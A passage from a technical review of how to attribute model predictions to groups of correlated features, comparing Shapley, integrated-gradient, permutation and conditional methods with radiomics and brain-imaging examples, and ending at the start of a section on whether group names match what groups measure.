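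A lender can record how many payments were under three months late and how many were over, or it can record the total number of late payments and how many were over three months late. Summed integrated gradients are the same either way because the change is linear, so the straight path used to compute them stays straight. But in one example, the summed Shapley value of the late-payment features rises from about 1/2 to 2/3. Both sums can change when a ratio replaces a feature. Replacing earnings with earnings divided by assets in a bankruptcy model lowers that group's summed integrated gradients from 0.58 to 0.49. Group Shapley values do not change under any reversible recoding within a group.

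Summed scores can also fall when an applicant's record gets worse. The researchers use the model

$$f=\sigma(-10+10x_1+10x_2-10x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The first two inputs describe late payments and the third can be read as an external credit score. With a baseline of zero, an applicant with values (2, 2, 2) has a summed late-payment score of 2.00. If $x_1$ rises to 4, the score falls to 1.50. The summed Shapley value also falls, from about 1.3 to 1.2, while the group Shapley value stays at 1.00.

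Chen, Chen and Ye call this drop absurd. It happens because the prediction is close to 1 for both applicants, so each applicant's scores must add up to about 1. Integrated gradients divides this total in proportion to each group's effect inside $\sigma$. For the first applicant, late payments add 40 and the credit score subtracts 20, a net effect of 20, so the scores are 2 and −1. For the second, the effects are 60 and −20, a net effect of 40, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The second applicant's late-payment score is lower because it has a smaller negative score to offset. Each explanation is consistent by itself, but comparing the two would mislead a reader.

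The researchers found a similar reversal in a model fitted to a public credit dataset. When they changed one applicant's record so that a payment 30–59 days late became 60–89 days late, the group's score fell under summed integrated gradients and summed Shapley values, but not under Owen values. A single applicant does not show how common such reversals are.

### Raw gradients, straight paths and suppressors

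Adding up raw gradients is meaningful only if the features share a scale. The gradient for a volume feature is 1,000 times larger when volume is in cubic centimetres than when it is in cubic millimetres, so the choice of unit could determine a group's score.

Standardizing the features solves this problem but doesn't settle which direction each feature should move in. A plain sum of slopes measures what happens when every feature in the group rises by one standard deviation. That suits volume and surface area, but not uniformity and variance, which move in opposite directions. A model with weights of 1 on uniformity and −1 on variance has a gradient sum of zero, yet raising uniformity and lowering variance by one standard deviation each changes the output by 2. Taking absolute values doesn't help, because two nearly identical features with weights of 12 and −10 would then score 22 instead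 of 2. It is better to measure the slope along a realistic direction of change, such as the cluster's first principal component. Integrated gradients takes both its scale and its direction from the difference between the patient and the baseline.

Even with grouping, the straight path can pass through impossible combinations of volume and surface area, and the group's sum includes the slopes there. This does not affect the group totals if the model is additive across groups, because every path then gives the same totals. For other models, the analyst can choose a different path. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a generative model to find a path through realistic images, but a few hundred patients may be too few to train a good generative model of radiomic features. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) needs no generative model, because its path depends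 on the slopes of the explained model, but the path is not designed to stay close to the data.

A group score can also hide a suppressor. In the PET example, where the model subtracts a reading of pure calibration error from the tumour reading, one patient's marginal Shapley values were 3 and −2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores. If both readings are in one group, the group's score is 1, which correctly describes their joint effect. But a label such as "tracer uptake" would suggest that both readings are signs of disease, although the calibration reading has no association with it. If the readings are in different groups, the calibration reading's group gets −2 and appears to lower the patient's risk.

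### Shuffling a group or leaving it out

*Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) extends permutation importance to groups. For each patient, the analyst replaces all of the group's values with those of another randomly chosen patient, then measures how much the model's error increases. This preserves the relations among features in the group but breaks their relations with other groups.

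If the model is additive across groups and predicts as well as possible, group $A$'s expected permutation score under squared error is $2\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f_A(X_A)\bigr)$. In the running example, the size group scores about 8 whether the weights on volume and surface area are 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 12 and −10. Shuffling the two features separately and adding their scores would give 8, 4 and 488 for the same three weightings.

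*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) compares this score with several alternatives. Leave-one-group-out importance removes the group, retrains the model and measures the increase in error. Leave-one-group-in importance trains a model on the group alone and measures how much it improves on always predicting the average. Group-only permutation approximates leave-one-group-in importance without retraining, by shuffling every feature outside the group. A Shapley version averages the group's contribution to accuracy over all combinations of groups.

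They simulated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten features. The first group contained noisy copies of a hidden variable $U$, the second was a near-copy of the first, and the third contained noisy copies of an independent variable $V$. The target was $2U+V$ plus a little noise. A support vector machine gave these scores:

| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group shuffled | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
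| Everything else shuffled | 6.04 | 5.90 | 1.76 |
| Shapley version | 4.12 | 4.01 | 1.54 |
| Group left out, model retrained | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Model trained on group alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |

Leaving out either of the first two groups does not reduce the model's accuracy, because the other group makes up for it. Dropping both based on these scores would lose most of that accuracy.

Shuffling also understates the importance of $U$, because near-copies in different groups split the credit just as single features do. If a linear model divided the weight on $U$ equally between the first two groups, the first three groups would each score 2, even though $U$ contributes four times as much variance to the target as $V$. Shuffling the first two groups together would give 8.

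Au and colleagues handle interchangeable groups by adding them one at a time, starting with the most predictive. Their procedure chose group 1 first in 46 of 100 random subsamples and group 2 first in the other 54. It always added group 3 next, which reduced the mean squared error from about 1.2 to 0.2. The remaining group passed a very low threshold for improvement only 15 times. A hospital could use the same procedure to decide whether a second type of scan is worth its cost.

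In another of their simulations, groups with equal roles received unequal scores. Three groups had the same formula and weights but different correlations among their features. When the model was a random forest, the least correlated group scored less than half as much as the most correlated one on the permutation-based measures. The trees tended to split first on features from the most correlated group, even features that did not affect the target. Some of the difference in scores may be genuine, because correlation changes how much a weighted sum varies. Radiomic clusters differ greatly in how correlated their features are, so a ranking of clusters may partly reflect those correlations.

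Another simulation compared a group of six features, two of which mattered, with a group of two features, one of which mattered. The three features that mattered had equal weights. The larger group scored about twice as high, as it should. Dividing each group's score by its number of features, as some researchers recommend, would have ranked the smaller group first.

### A proposal for radiomics

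Stüber, Coors and Ingrisch (2023), in *Revitalize the Potential of Radiomics*, propose using grouped permutation, refitting and Shapley scores to make radiomic explanations more stable. To show why this is needed, they trained a random forest 1,000 times on resampled data from 897 lung nodules with 136 features. The models predicted malignancy well, with an average area under the curve of 0.880. They counted a feature as important in a run if its permutation score was above that run's average. Forty-six features were important in at least one run, but the most frequent was important in only 75.6% of runs, and the fifth most frequent in fewer than 40%.

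The pipeline included a correlation filter, so the researchers concluded that correlation was not the only cause of the instability. But the filter may have contributed to it, since it can keep a different one of several nearly identical features each time the data change. Grouped scores could test this explanation if the groups stayed fixed across all runs. The researchers planned to compare groups based on clinical meaning, feature type and clustering, but did not report results for grouped scores.

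### Correlation and statistical power

Ordinary shuffling creates unrealistic combinations across groups. Conditional permutation avoids this by shuffling only the part of a group that the other features cannot predict:

$$\tilde X_A=\mathbb{E}[X_A\mid X_{-A}]+\text{shuffled residuals},$$

where $X_{-A}$ contains all the features outside the group. The drawback is that strong correlation leaves very little to shuffle. If volume and surface area have a correlation of 0.97, surface area predicts all but 6% of the variance in volume. Volume's conditional score is then only 6% of its ordinary score in a linear model, and it may be too small to distinguish from noise.

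In *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) argue that grouping restores some of the lost power. They simulated 1,000 cases with ten groups of five features. The correlation between features was 0.8 within groups and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 between groups. The target was a weighted sum of one feature from each of five groups, plus noise.

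Their experiments compare methods for scoring groups, so they do not measure how much power single features lose. A calculation for their design gives an idea. A relevant feature's expected conditional score is proportional to the share of its variance that the features outside the scored set can't predict:

| Correlation between groups | Share left when scoring the feature alone | Share left when scoring its group |
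|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 20% |

Grouping quadruples the signal when the groups are independent. It does not increase the signal when features correlate as strongly across groups as within them, because the groups do not reflect the structure of the data. Analysts can therefore expect a useful gain only if the clusters are clearly separated.

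Chamma and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times for each setting. Their method, which combines conditional permutation with a neural network, falsely flagged irrelevant groups at the intended rate of 5%. Ordinary shuffling with the same kind of network produced too many false positives when the groups were strongly correlated. Both methods were good at ranking relevant groups above irrelevant ones, so a good ranking does not guarantee valid significance tests. A grouped Shapley score for accuracy ranked the groups well at low correlations, but its area under the curve fell from about 0.95 to 0.76 at high correlations. The score assigns importance to irrelevant groups that correlate with relevant ones.

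They also predicted the age of 8,357 UK Biobank participants from 16 predefined groups of brain and social measurements, ranging from one feature to 1,485. All but one of the brain-imaging groups were highly important, and education and lifestyle were also among the top predictors. A model without the non-significant groups performed about as well as the full one, with an average error of 2.9 years. This suggests that the method discarded little useful information, although nobody knows which groups matter.

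Conditional scores are particularly vulnerable to dependence that the clustering missed. If a correlation cutoff leaves uptake, volume and total lesion glycolysis in three separate clusters, all three conditional scores are zero, even if the outcome depends only on these features, because any two of them determine the third. Leaving out one cluster and retraining a sufficiently flexible model also gives a score of zero. Putting all three features in one group gives that group a nonzero score.

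### Reliance and predictive value

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that, for the best possible predictor under squared error, a feature's conditional permutation score is exactly twice the increase in error from leaving the feature out and refitting. The same algebra works for a group, so both methods estimate what the group adds to the information in the other features.

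Real models are imperfect, so the two estimates can differ. Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote Christoph Molnar's view that refitting describes the learning algorithm, while conditional permutation describes a single model. They accept the practical difference but regard the model as a means of learning about the data. Their view suits a researcher looking for signs of disease, but a hospital that has to audit the model it already uses needs Molnar's distinction.

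A group can score low on added information and still be relevant. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) argues that correlated inputs carrying the same predictive signal can all legitimately receive credit. In Au and colleagues' simulation, each of the first two groups predicted most of the target by itself but added nothing to the other.

The appropriate score therefore depends on the question:

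| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How much did the group contribute to one patient's prediction? | Group Shapley value, or summed integrated gradients if the model is additive across groups |
| How much does this model's accuracy rely on the group? | Increase in error after shuffling the group |
| What does the group add to the other groups? | Conditional permutation, or leaving the group out and retraining |
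| How well does the group predict on its own? | Training a model on the group alone |

Suppose a hospital's model uses volume but ignores surface area, and the analyst puts the two features in separate groups. Shuffling volume greatly increases the model's error, but retraining without it barely increases the error because the new model can use surface area. A software fault that corrupted the volume measurements would still ruin the current model's predictions, even though the hospital could replace it with a model that doesn't need volume.

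## Remedies that do not cluster the data

Instead of clustering correlated features, an analyst can estimate how they depend on each other, average explanations over many trained models, convert the features into independent ones, or take the groups from the model instead of the data. A full remedy would produce scores that meet four tests: they do not depend on how credit is divided among near-identical features, they remain stable after retraining, they do not rely on unrealistic inputs, and they have a definite meaning. None of these remedies meets all four tests by itself, but most of them can be combined with grouping.

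### Estimating the conditional distribution

The conditional Shapley method fills in missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones. This avoids running the model on impossible tumours if the analyst can estimate which values are plausible. Aas and colleagues developed three estimators for this.

The Gaussian estimator treats the features as jointly normal. If the features in $S$ are known, it draws the missing ones from a normal distribution with mean

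$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),$$

where $\mu$ contains the features' averages and $\Sigma$ their covariances. For example, if volume and surface area have a correlation of 0.9 and a patient's standardized volume is 1.5, the estimator draws surface areas around 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.44. The marginal rule would draw them around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

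The copula estimator replaces each feature's values with normally distributed ones in the same rank order. It then applies the same formula and converts the results back to the original scale. This handles skewed features and captures the curved relation between a sphere's diameter and its volume. However, both estimators miss the relation between a symmetric feature and its square.

The nearest-sample estimator can follow such a curve. It compares the patient with every training case $i$ on the known features, using a distance $D_i$ that allows for their correlations. Each case gets a weight of $w_i=e^{-D_i^2/2\sigma^2}$, and the estimate is

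$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_S,x^{(i)}_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If a patient has $x=2$, the cases with the most weight have $x^2$ close to 4, so the estimator fills in realistic values of $x^2$. With a very large $\sigma$, all cases get equal weight and the method becomes the marginal rule.

Close neighbours become rare as the number of known features grows. Suppose there are 300 patients with jointly normal features, and $\sigma$ is 0.1, as Aas and colleagues set it in several tests. For a patient with average values, the weights add up to about 30 with one known feature, 6 with two and 1.5 with three, so with three the estimate rests on little more than one patient. Aas and colleagues recommend using nearest samples for up to three known features and the Gaussian or copula estimator for more.

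They tested the estimators on simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional values. In the hardest test, ten skewed features with occasional extreme values fed a boosted-tree model:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (marginal rule) | 1.18 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.18 |
| Copula | 0.53 |
| Gaussian | 0.38 |
| Nearest samples | 0.31 |
| Nearest samples combined with copula | 0.24 |
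| Nearest samples combined with Gaussian | 0.20 |

No estimator was best in every test. In tests with three features, the Gaussian estimator was generally best for normal data, while nearest samples were best when the data formed two separate clouds. The marginal rule's error is its distance from conditional values, so an analyst who wants to know which inputs the model uses would not count all of it as error.

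Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The true scores are unknown for real data, so they checked the filled-in values. The marginal rule produced combinations far outside the range of the training data, while the combined estimator stayed within it. For one customer, the two methods gave the variability of the credit card balance scores with opposite signs.

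Radiomic datasets often have more features than patients. The Gaussian formula then fails for large sets of known features, because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the matrix invertible by shrinking the covariances towards a simpler pattern. It also saves time by sampling fewer combinations of strongly correlated features, then reweighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

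By default, Corr-SHAP inserts the conditional mean of each missing feature instead of averaging the prediction over many draws. This gives the correct conditional value for a linear model but not for most others. For example, if $f=x_1^2$ and $x_1$ is standard normal, the expected prediction when nothing is known is 1, but inserting the mean gives 0. El Hamdi and colleagues used boosted trees, which are not linear.

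They report lower variance and more stable rankings than Kernel SHAP on datasets of 8 to 15 features. They also report that their scores closely match Kernel SHAP's, which is puzzling because their method is meant to account for correlation and Kernel SHAP ignores it.

A good conditional estimate avoids unrealistic inputs and reduces the effect of retraining, but the scores still depend on the number of near-copies and can credit features that the model ignores. The combined estimator takes about as long as Kernel SHAP if the analyst fixes $\sigma$, but choosing $\sigma$ from the data is slow. This remedy suits questions about the information in the data when a study has few features and many patients.

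### Averaging over retrained models

If retraining moves credit between near-copies, averaging the scores from many training runs should cancel much of the movement. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes a way to do this called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). DASH trains 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings and lets each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models rely on different near-copies. It discards the models that predict clearly worse than the best one, selects up to 30 of the rest that differ most in the features they use, and averages their marginal Shapley values.

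The researchers measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from 50 repeated runs. They compared DASH with a single tuned model and with a simpler average over 30 models that differ only in their random seed:

| Data | Single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
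| Breast cancer | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Superconductors | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| California house prices | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Averaging over seeds is therefore enough for linear data, and most of DASH's benefit comes from explaining several independently trained models. A bigger model does not help, as a single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.94 in the linear simulation, lower than the tuned model. This fits the explanation that an early choice between nearly identical features affects every later tree.

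Averaging reduces the variation due to the choice of patients much less than the variation due to training. The breast cancer, superconductor and house-price runs kept the data split fixed, so their stability figures reflect only the randomness of training. In a separate simulation, Caraker and colleagues combined seven datasets with seven training seeds. Compared with a single model, DASH reduced the variation due to training by 86% but the variation due to the data by only 31%. A radiomic ranking based on a few hundred patients could therefore change with a new sample, even after averaging.

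#### How many models to average

In their paper on the impossibility theorem, Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models. The number comes from a short calculation. Suppose two features' scores differ by $\Delta$ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models. After averaging over $M$ models, the standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt M$, so the features appear in the wrong order at most 5% of the time if

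$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Twenty-five models are enough if $\Delta$ is at least a third of $\sigma$, but some pairs of features need far more. For two size measures in the breast cancer data, $\Delta$ was only about 0.15 times $\sigma$, so the pair needs 120 models. With 25 models, it still had a reversal rate of 30%.

If two features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and training more models cannot settle their order. Their average scores converge, but which one is slightly ahead still depends on chance. The researchers therefore report a tie if the average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. DASH avoids the contradiction in their theorem by giving up a complete ranking. A tie can also mean that the analyst trained too few models to detect a small difference.

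Many datasets don't need 25 models. The researchers suggest starting with five, training another five if some pairs look unstable, and continuing to 25 only for borderline cases. Across 37 datasets, this procedure would have required about 12 models on average.

#### What the averaged scores describe

DASH's scores can be stable and still divide credit among nearly identical features. In the running example, if training favours volume and surface area equally often, their average scores both approach 1.5. Texture, with a score of 2, then ranks first in every repetition, even though the size features together contribute 3.

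It also matters whether scores are averaged before or after taking absolute values. The first-mover paper averages each patient's signed scores across models, while the impossibility paper averages importances that already use absolute values. Suppose one training run gives volume and surface area weights of 12 and −10, and another gives them −10 and 12. For a patient with a value of 1 on both features, each feature's signed scores average 1 and its absolute scores average 11, although the two features together add only 2 to the prediction. Averaging signed scores is safer when near-copies can have opposite weights.

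DASH does not remove unrealistic inputs, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, because every model is still scored with the marginal rule. Its averages describe what a type of model tends to learn from the data rather than what one particular model does. If a hospital's model does not use surface area, an average score of 1.5 for surface area would misdescribe it. Caraker and colleagues suggest using DASH as an audit and reporting its results next to the scores of the model in use.

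In a linear simulation, one DASH run took 140 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for tuning and explaining a single model. The extra time is modest for a researcher who wants to publish a ranking that others can reproduce. DASH is less useful to a doctor who wants to understand one prediction, because that requires scores for the model that made it.

### Converting the features into independent ones

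Near-copies cause trouble because they vary together, so *Disentangled Feature Importance* replaces the original features with independent variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_d$, scores those, and then converts the scores back to scores for the original features. It finds the independent variables through optimal transport, which reshapes one distribution into another while moving the cases as little as possible.

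The score of each independent variable is based on how much the expected outcome varies when that variable changes and the others stay fixed. If $V_j$ is this variance for $Z_j$, and $S_l(z)$ is the expected value of feature $l$ when $Z=z$, the score of feature $l$ is

$$\phi_l=\sum_j \mathbb{E}\left[V_j\left(\frac{\partial S_l}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right].$$

A feature thus receives credit from each independent variable according to how strongly it responds to that variable.

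For two standardized normal features with correlation $\rho$ and linear weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_1+\phi_2=\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+2\rho\beta_1\beta_2,\qquad \phi_1-\phi_2=(1-\rho^2)(\beta_1^2-\beta_2^2).$$

The scores sum to the total variance that the features explain. At a correlation of 0.9, weights of 1 and 0 give scores of 0.60 and 0.40, while two weights of 0.5 give scores of 0.48 each. The scores change far less than the weights, but the feature with the larger weight still ranks first.

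In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome is $5x_1$ plus noise, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The formula gives $x_1$ a score of 17 and the second feature a score of 8. Refitting without $x_1$ would give $x_1$ a score of only 9, because the second feature can replace most of it.

The scores depend on how the analyst constructs the independent variables. For two exact copies, the formula above gives each copy half of the explained variance. The paper also works through a version in which the first independent variable is the copies' shared value. Each copy then gets credit for all the explained variance, so their scores add up to twice the total. In this version, adding scores within a group would make ten copies look ten times as important as one.

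#### Features that are related but uncorrelated

The method can also give surprising results when features have a nonlinear relation. In another of the paper's examples, one feature is $U$ and the other is a standardized version of $U^2$. Suppose $U$ is standard normal, the outcome equals $U$, and the first independent variable is also $U$. The formula then gives $U$ a score of 1 and its standardized square a score of 2. The square scores higher because it changes steeply with $U$ at extreme values, even though it cannot predict the outcome's sign.

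A simulation with 2,000 cases used the more realistic version of the method, which has to estimate the independent variables. The outcome was $5x_1$ plus noise, and a second feature was $3x_1^2$ plus noise, so the two features were uncorrelated but strongly dependent. Leave-out methods gave almost all the importance to $x_1$, while disentangled importance and a Shapley score for predictive power gave some of it to the second feature.

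The paper describes this setting as misspecified for its method but defends crediting the second feature because it reveals the magnitude of $x_1$. But the magnitude does not reveal the sign, so the second feature's exact Shapley score is zero, as in the earlier example of $x$ and $x^2$. Its credit in the simulation presumably comes from estimation error. The test shows that the method can respond to dependence that correlation misses, but not that it assigns the right amount of credit.

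#### Costs and uses

The estimator for disentangled importance averages predictions for real cases, so it does not rely on unrealistic inputs. It also avoids refitting the model for every feature. Its scores describe the relation between features and outcome in a population, so they cannot explain a single patient's prediction or show which inputs a particular model uses.

The main difficulty is estimating the independent variables when there are many features and few cases. The paper nonetheless applies the method to 611 HIV samples with 832 features in 14 biological groups, adding the scores within each group. The highest-ranked groups describe the site where a particular antibody binds to the virus and the nearby sugar molecules that can affect binding, which agrees with an earlier analysis. This agreement is encouraging, but the true scores are unknown. The method is most useful for finding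 which measurements carry a shared signal across a large dataset, if the relations between features are close to linear.

### Taking groups from the model

*Shapley Sets* groups features that interact in the model. It tests whether the effect of changing some features depends on the values of others, and keeps dividing the features until no group can be split further. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to $d\log d$ for $d$ features, far more slowly than the number of possible combinations. Each group gets a single score for its combined effect. Because features in different groups do not interact, the marginal Shapley values of a group's features add up to the group's score, which was not the case in the earlier product of three features.

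Grouping features by their interactions does not help with near-copies in an additive model. A model with weights of 12 on volume, −10 on surface area and 1 on texture has no interactions, so each feature forms its own group. The scores still change when retraining divides the weights differently between volume and surface area.

The groups can also change between training runs. One run might produce $x_{\text{vol}}x_{\text{tex}}+x_{\text{surf}}$ and another $x_{\text{surf}}x_{\text{tex}}+x_{\text{vol}}$. If volume and surface area are near-copies, the two models make almost the same predictions, but texture is grouped with volume in the first and with surface area in the second. The grouping also depends on how the model responds when volume changes and surface area does not, which rarely happens in real tumours.

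*Sum-of-Parts* (2025) builds the groups into a neural network instead. The network learns the groups during training and predicts by adding up their contributions, so the explanation matches the calculation. The paper proves that scores for single features must be wrong for some simple products of features, while suitable groups can reach zero error.

Single-feature scores can fail to match the effects of removing features when a model multiplies those features. Let $f=x_1x_2$, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. To match these effects, the two scores would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible. For any pair of scores, the errors for the three removals add up to at least 1. Putting both features in one group with a score of 1 gives no error, provided that removing either feature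 cancels the group's contribution.

The theorem supports grouping features that interact in the target function, not features that are redundant. The paper calls interacting features "correlated", though they can be statistically independent. Under this definition, two independent coin tosses belong in one group if the target multiplies them, but two near-copies that the target only adds do not, even though a redundancy cluster should join them.

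Groups derived from a model are better for explaining how that model combines its inputs. *Shapley Sets* can find these groups for an existing model, while *Sum-of-Parts* requires further training and produces a new model. A tree model that uses many features together may have so many interactions that nearly every feature ends up in one group.

### Combining these remedies with grouping

Conditional estimation works well with clusters. The features in a cluster are always known or missing together, so the analyst only has to model the relations between clusters. If one cluster contains both $x$ and $x^2$, for example, the estimator never has to fill in one from the other. The scores also no longer depend on the number of near-copies. The nearest-sample method can still fail when clusters are large, because knowing one cluster may mean comparing samples on dozens of features. Measuring distances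 on one summary per cluster would reduce this problem, but could lose relations that the summary misses.

Averaging over models can also be combined with grouping. The analyst fixes the groups, calculates each patient's signed group scores for every model, and averages the scores across models. In the running example, size scores 3 and texture scores 2 in every model, so averaging changes nothing. Averaging becomes useful when clusters are correlated with each other, because retraining can then shift credit between them. Better groups reduce $\sigma$ in the formula for the number of models, so averaging may need fewer models.

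An analyst can merge redundancy clusters and interaction groups by joining any that share a feature. This keeps near-copies together and leaves no interactions between the final groups, but it can create one very large group. The analyst can instead keep the redundancy clusters and calculate group Shapley values, which allow interactions between clusters.

Some newer scores already account for dependence between features. BlockCIR scores a set of correlated features as one unit, according to how closely they move with the model's output. MCIR, described earlier, measures what a feature adds to its strongly dependent neighbours. The two scores can differ completely for a near-copy of another feature, which may belong to a high-scoring block but add almost nothing to its neighbours.

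## Checking a grouped explanation

A ranking of groups can mislead even when the calculation behind it is correct. For example, the clusters may depend on which patients were in the study, or a group called "texture" may mostly measure tumour size. An analyst can look for such problems by changing one part of the analysis at a time. Starting with the clusters makes sense because the other checks need fixed groups.

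### Repeating the clustering

To test the clusters, the analyst clusters the features again while keeping the model and the explained patients the same. The analyst should repeat the clustering on random subsets of the patients (as in consensus clustering), with a few nearby cutoffs, and with at least one other dependence measure, such as distance correlation with its own cutoff.

Some clusters will almost always change from one sample to the next. If two normally distributed features have a measured correlation of 0.80 in 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. A cutoff of 0.8 could therefore group them in one sample and separate them in another. Even with 300 patients, the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.84.

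A change in the grouping does harm when it alters the ranking of the groups. Suppose a linear model gives one patient's size features a total score of 3 and the texture features a total of 2. Another feature contributes 1.5 and has a correlation of about 0.8 with both sets. Size leads by 4.5 to 2 if this feature joins the size cluster, but texture leads by 3.5 to 3 if it joins the texture cluster. Scoring the borderline feature separately, which gives 3, 2 and 1.5, is safer than reporting whichever ranking the clustering produced first.

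Scores from different groupings are not directly comparable, as Naudot and colleagues warn, so the analyst needs something that stays the same across the repeats, such as a pair of features. If the cluster containing volume outranks the cluster containing contrast in 95% of the repeats, the claim that size matters more than texture doesn't depend much on the clustering. If the figure is close to 50%, the data don't support a ranking. If volume and contrast often end up in the same cluster, the analyst should not rank size against texture.

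Clustering with a nonlinear measure may also merge two clusters that were separate under correlation, such as one for mean brightness and one for brightness variance. The analyst can then score the merged cluster as one group and check whether the main conclusion changes.

Measuring how much dependence remains between the groups also helps. Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, did something similar for feature families when they filtered 4,892 brain-scan features down to 463. They calculated the average absolute correlation within and between families, the 95th percentile of the absolute correlations, and the percentage of pairs above 0.8. The last two figures are useful because an average over thousands of pairs can hide a few very strong correlations.

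### Retraining on different people

Once the groups are fixed, the analyst can retrain the model and see whether the groups' ranking changes. Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025), in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, did this with brain scans of 39,625 people in UK Biobank. They used 179 measures, such as the volume or thickness of a brain region, to train one boosted-tree model to predict age and another to predict fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). They sorted the measures into 16 groups by anatomy, such as the frontal lobe, the hippocampus and the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces). On people not used in training, the age model explained 58% of the variance and the intelligence model only 6%.

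To test the rankings, they split the data into four parts of about 10,000 people and trained a model on each. They compared the four rankings using a weighted Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Besides Shapley values, they used SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance), which divides the model's improvement in accuracy, rather than a single prediction, among the features.

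| Score | Items in the ranking | Agreement, age | Agreement, fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 179 features | 0.79–0.81 | 0.20–0.39 |
| SAGE | 179 features | 0.72–0.77 | 0.14–0.36 |
| SAGE | 16 groups | 0.84–0.92 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Conditional Shapley | 16 groups | 0.95–0.98 | 0.81–0.90 |

The group rankings agreed much better, especially for fluid intelligence. The two SAGE rows give the clearest comparison, because the marginal and conditional rows differ in both value function and grouping. Summing the marginal values within each of the 16 groups would separate these two effects.

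Kropiunig and Sørensen attribute part of the improvement to the shorter list. Many of the 179 features have nearly equal scores, so their order is largely random. Combining them into 16 totals creates larger gaps, and any grouping would do this to some extent, even a meaningless one. A shorter list does not create agreement by itself, since random rankings have an average τ of 0 at any length.

A simple control is to assign the features to random groups of the same sizes, add up the scores within each group and calculate τ again. If τ is almost as high for the random groups as for the anatomical ones, the improvement comes mainly from having fewer and larger units. Well-chosen groups should give a higher τ than random ones, because credit can still shift between near-copies that fall in different random groups.

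Retraining on the same people is a much weaker test than retraining on different people. When Kropiunig and Sørensen changed the learning rate and tree depth but kept the data, the single-feature rankings for fluid intelligence agreed at 0.84 to 0.97. With different people, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.39. A radiomics team with 300 patients cannot split them into four useful parts, but it can train on two separate halves. Random 80% samples are a weaker test because any two of them share most of their patients.

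A stable ranking can also come from a model that predicts poorly. The group rankings for fluid intelligence agreed well even though the model explained only 6% of the variance. The researchers therefore tested whether each group's conditional Shapley values were associated with people's actual age or intelligence in the test set. Ten of the 16 groups passed for age and nine for intelligence. Some influential inputs did not pass, which suggests that the model had partly learned noise. A group can pass just because it is correlated with another group, so passing doesn't show that the model uses it.

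### Large groups

A large group can score higher than a small one because more of its features matter, but also because it fits more noise. Suppose an analyst fits an unpenalized linear regression to 200 patients, and a group of 40 features has no relation to the outcome. The model still uses these features to fit some of the noise, so their combined contribution to the training patients' predictions has a variance of about $40/200=0.2$ times the noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the group's average absolute score is about 0.36. A single useful feature with a standardized weight of 0.4 scores only 0.32, so the useless group ranks higher.

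This can happen even when the features in the group are strongly correlated, unless some of them are exact combinations of others. Penalizing large weights reduces the effect, and so does scoring a model trained on more patients.

The analyst can measure the effect of group size by giving each patient another patient's values for the whole group, then retraining the model and scoring the group again. The shuffled group has the same size and internal correlations as the real one but no information about the outcome. If the real group does not score clearly higher than several shuffled versions, its size may explain its rank. Ordinary permutation importance does not test this because it does not retrain the model.

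A larger group does not always rank higher. In the age model, the frontal lobe ranked second, ahead of two small structures, the nucleus accumbens and the thalamus. When Kropiunig and Sørensen merged the frontal lobe with the rest of the cortex, going from 16 groups to 12, the cortex ranked below both. This may have happened because lobes with opposite effects on a person's predicted age partly cancelled out. That explanation is more likely than Kropiunig and Sørensen's suggestion that too many weak features may average out the effect of strong ones, because the group Shapley formula does not average over features.

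Taking absolute values before combining features prevents this cancellation but favours large groups. Christodoulou and colleagues took the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature and aggregated these by type of MRI scan. They found that the four types made balanced contributions to a model that distinguishes brain tumours from the effects of treatment. If they summed the values, each type's total depends partly on how many of the model's 50 features came from it. Adding the signed values within each type for each examination, before taking absolute values, would show whether the balance remains.

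### Whether a group measures what its name suggests

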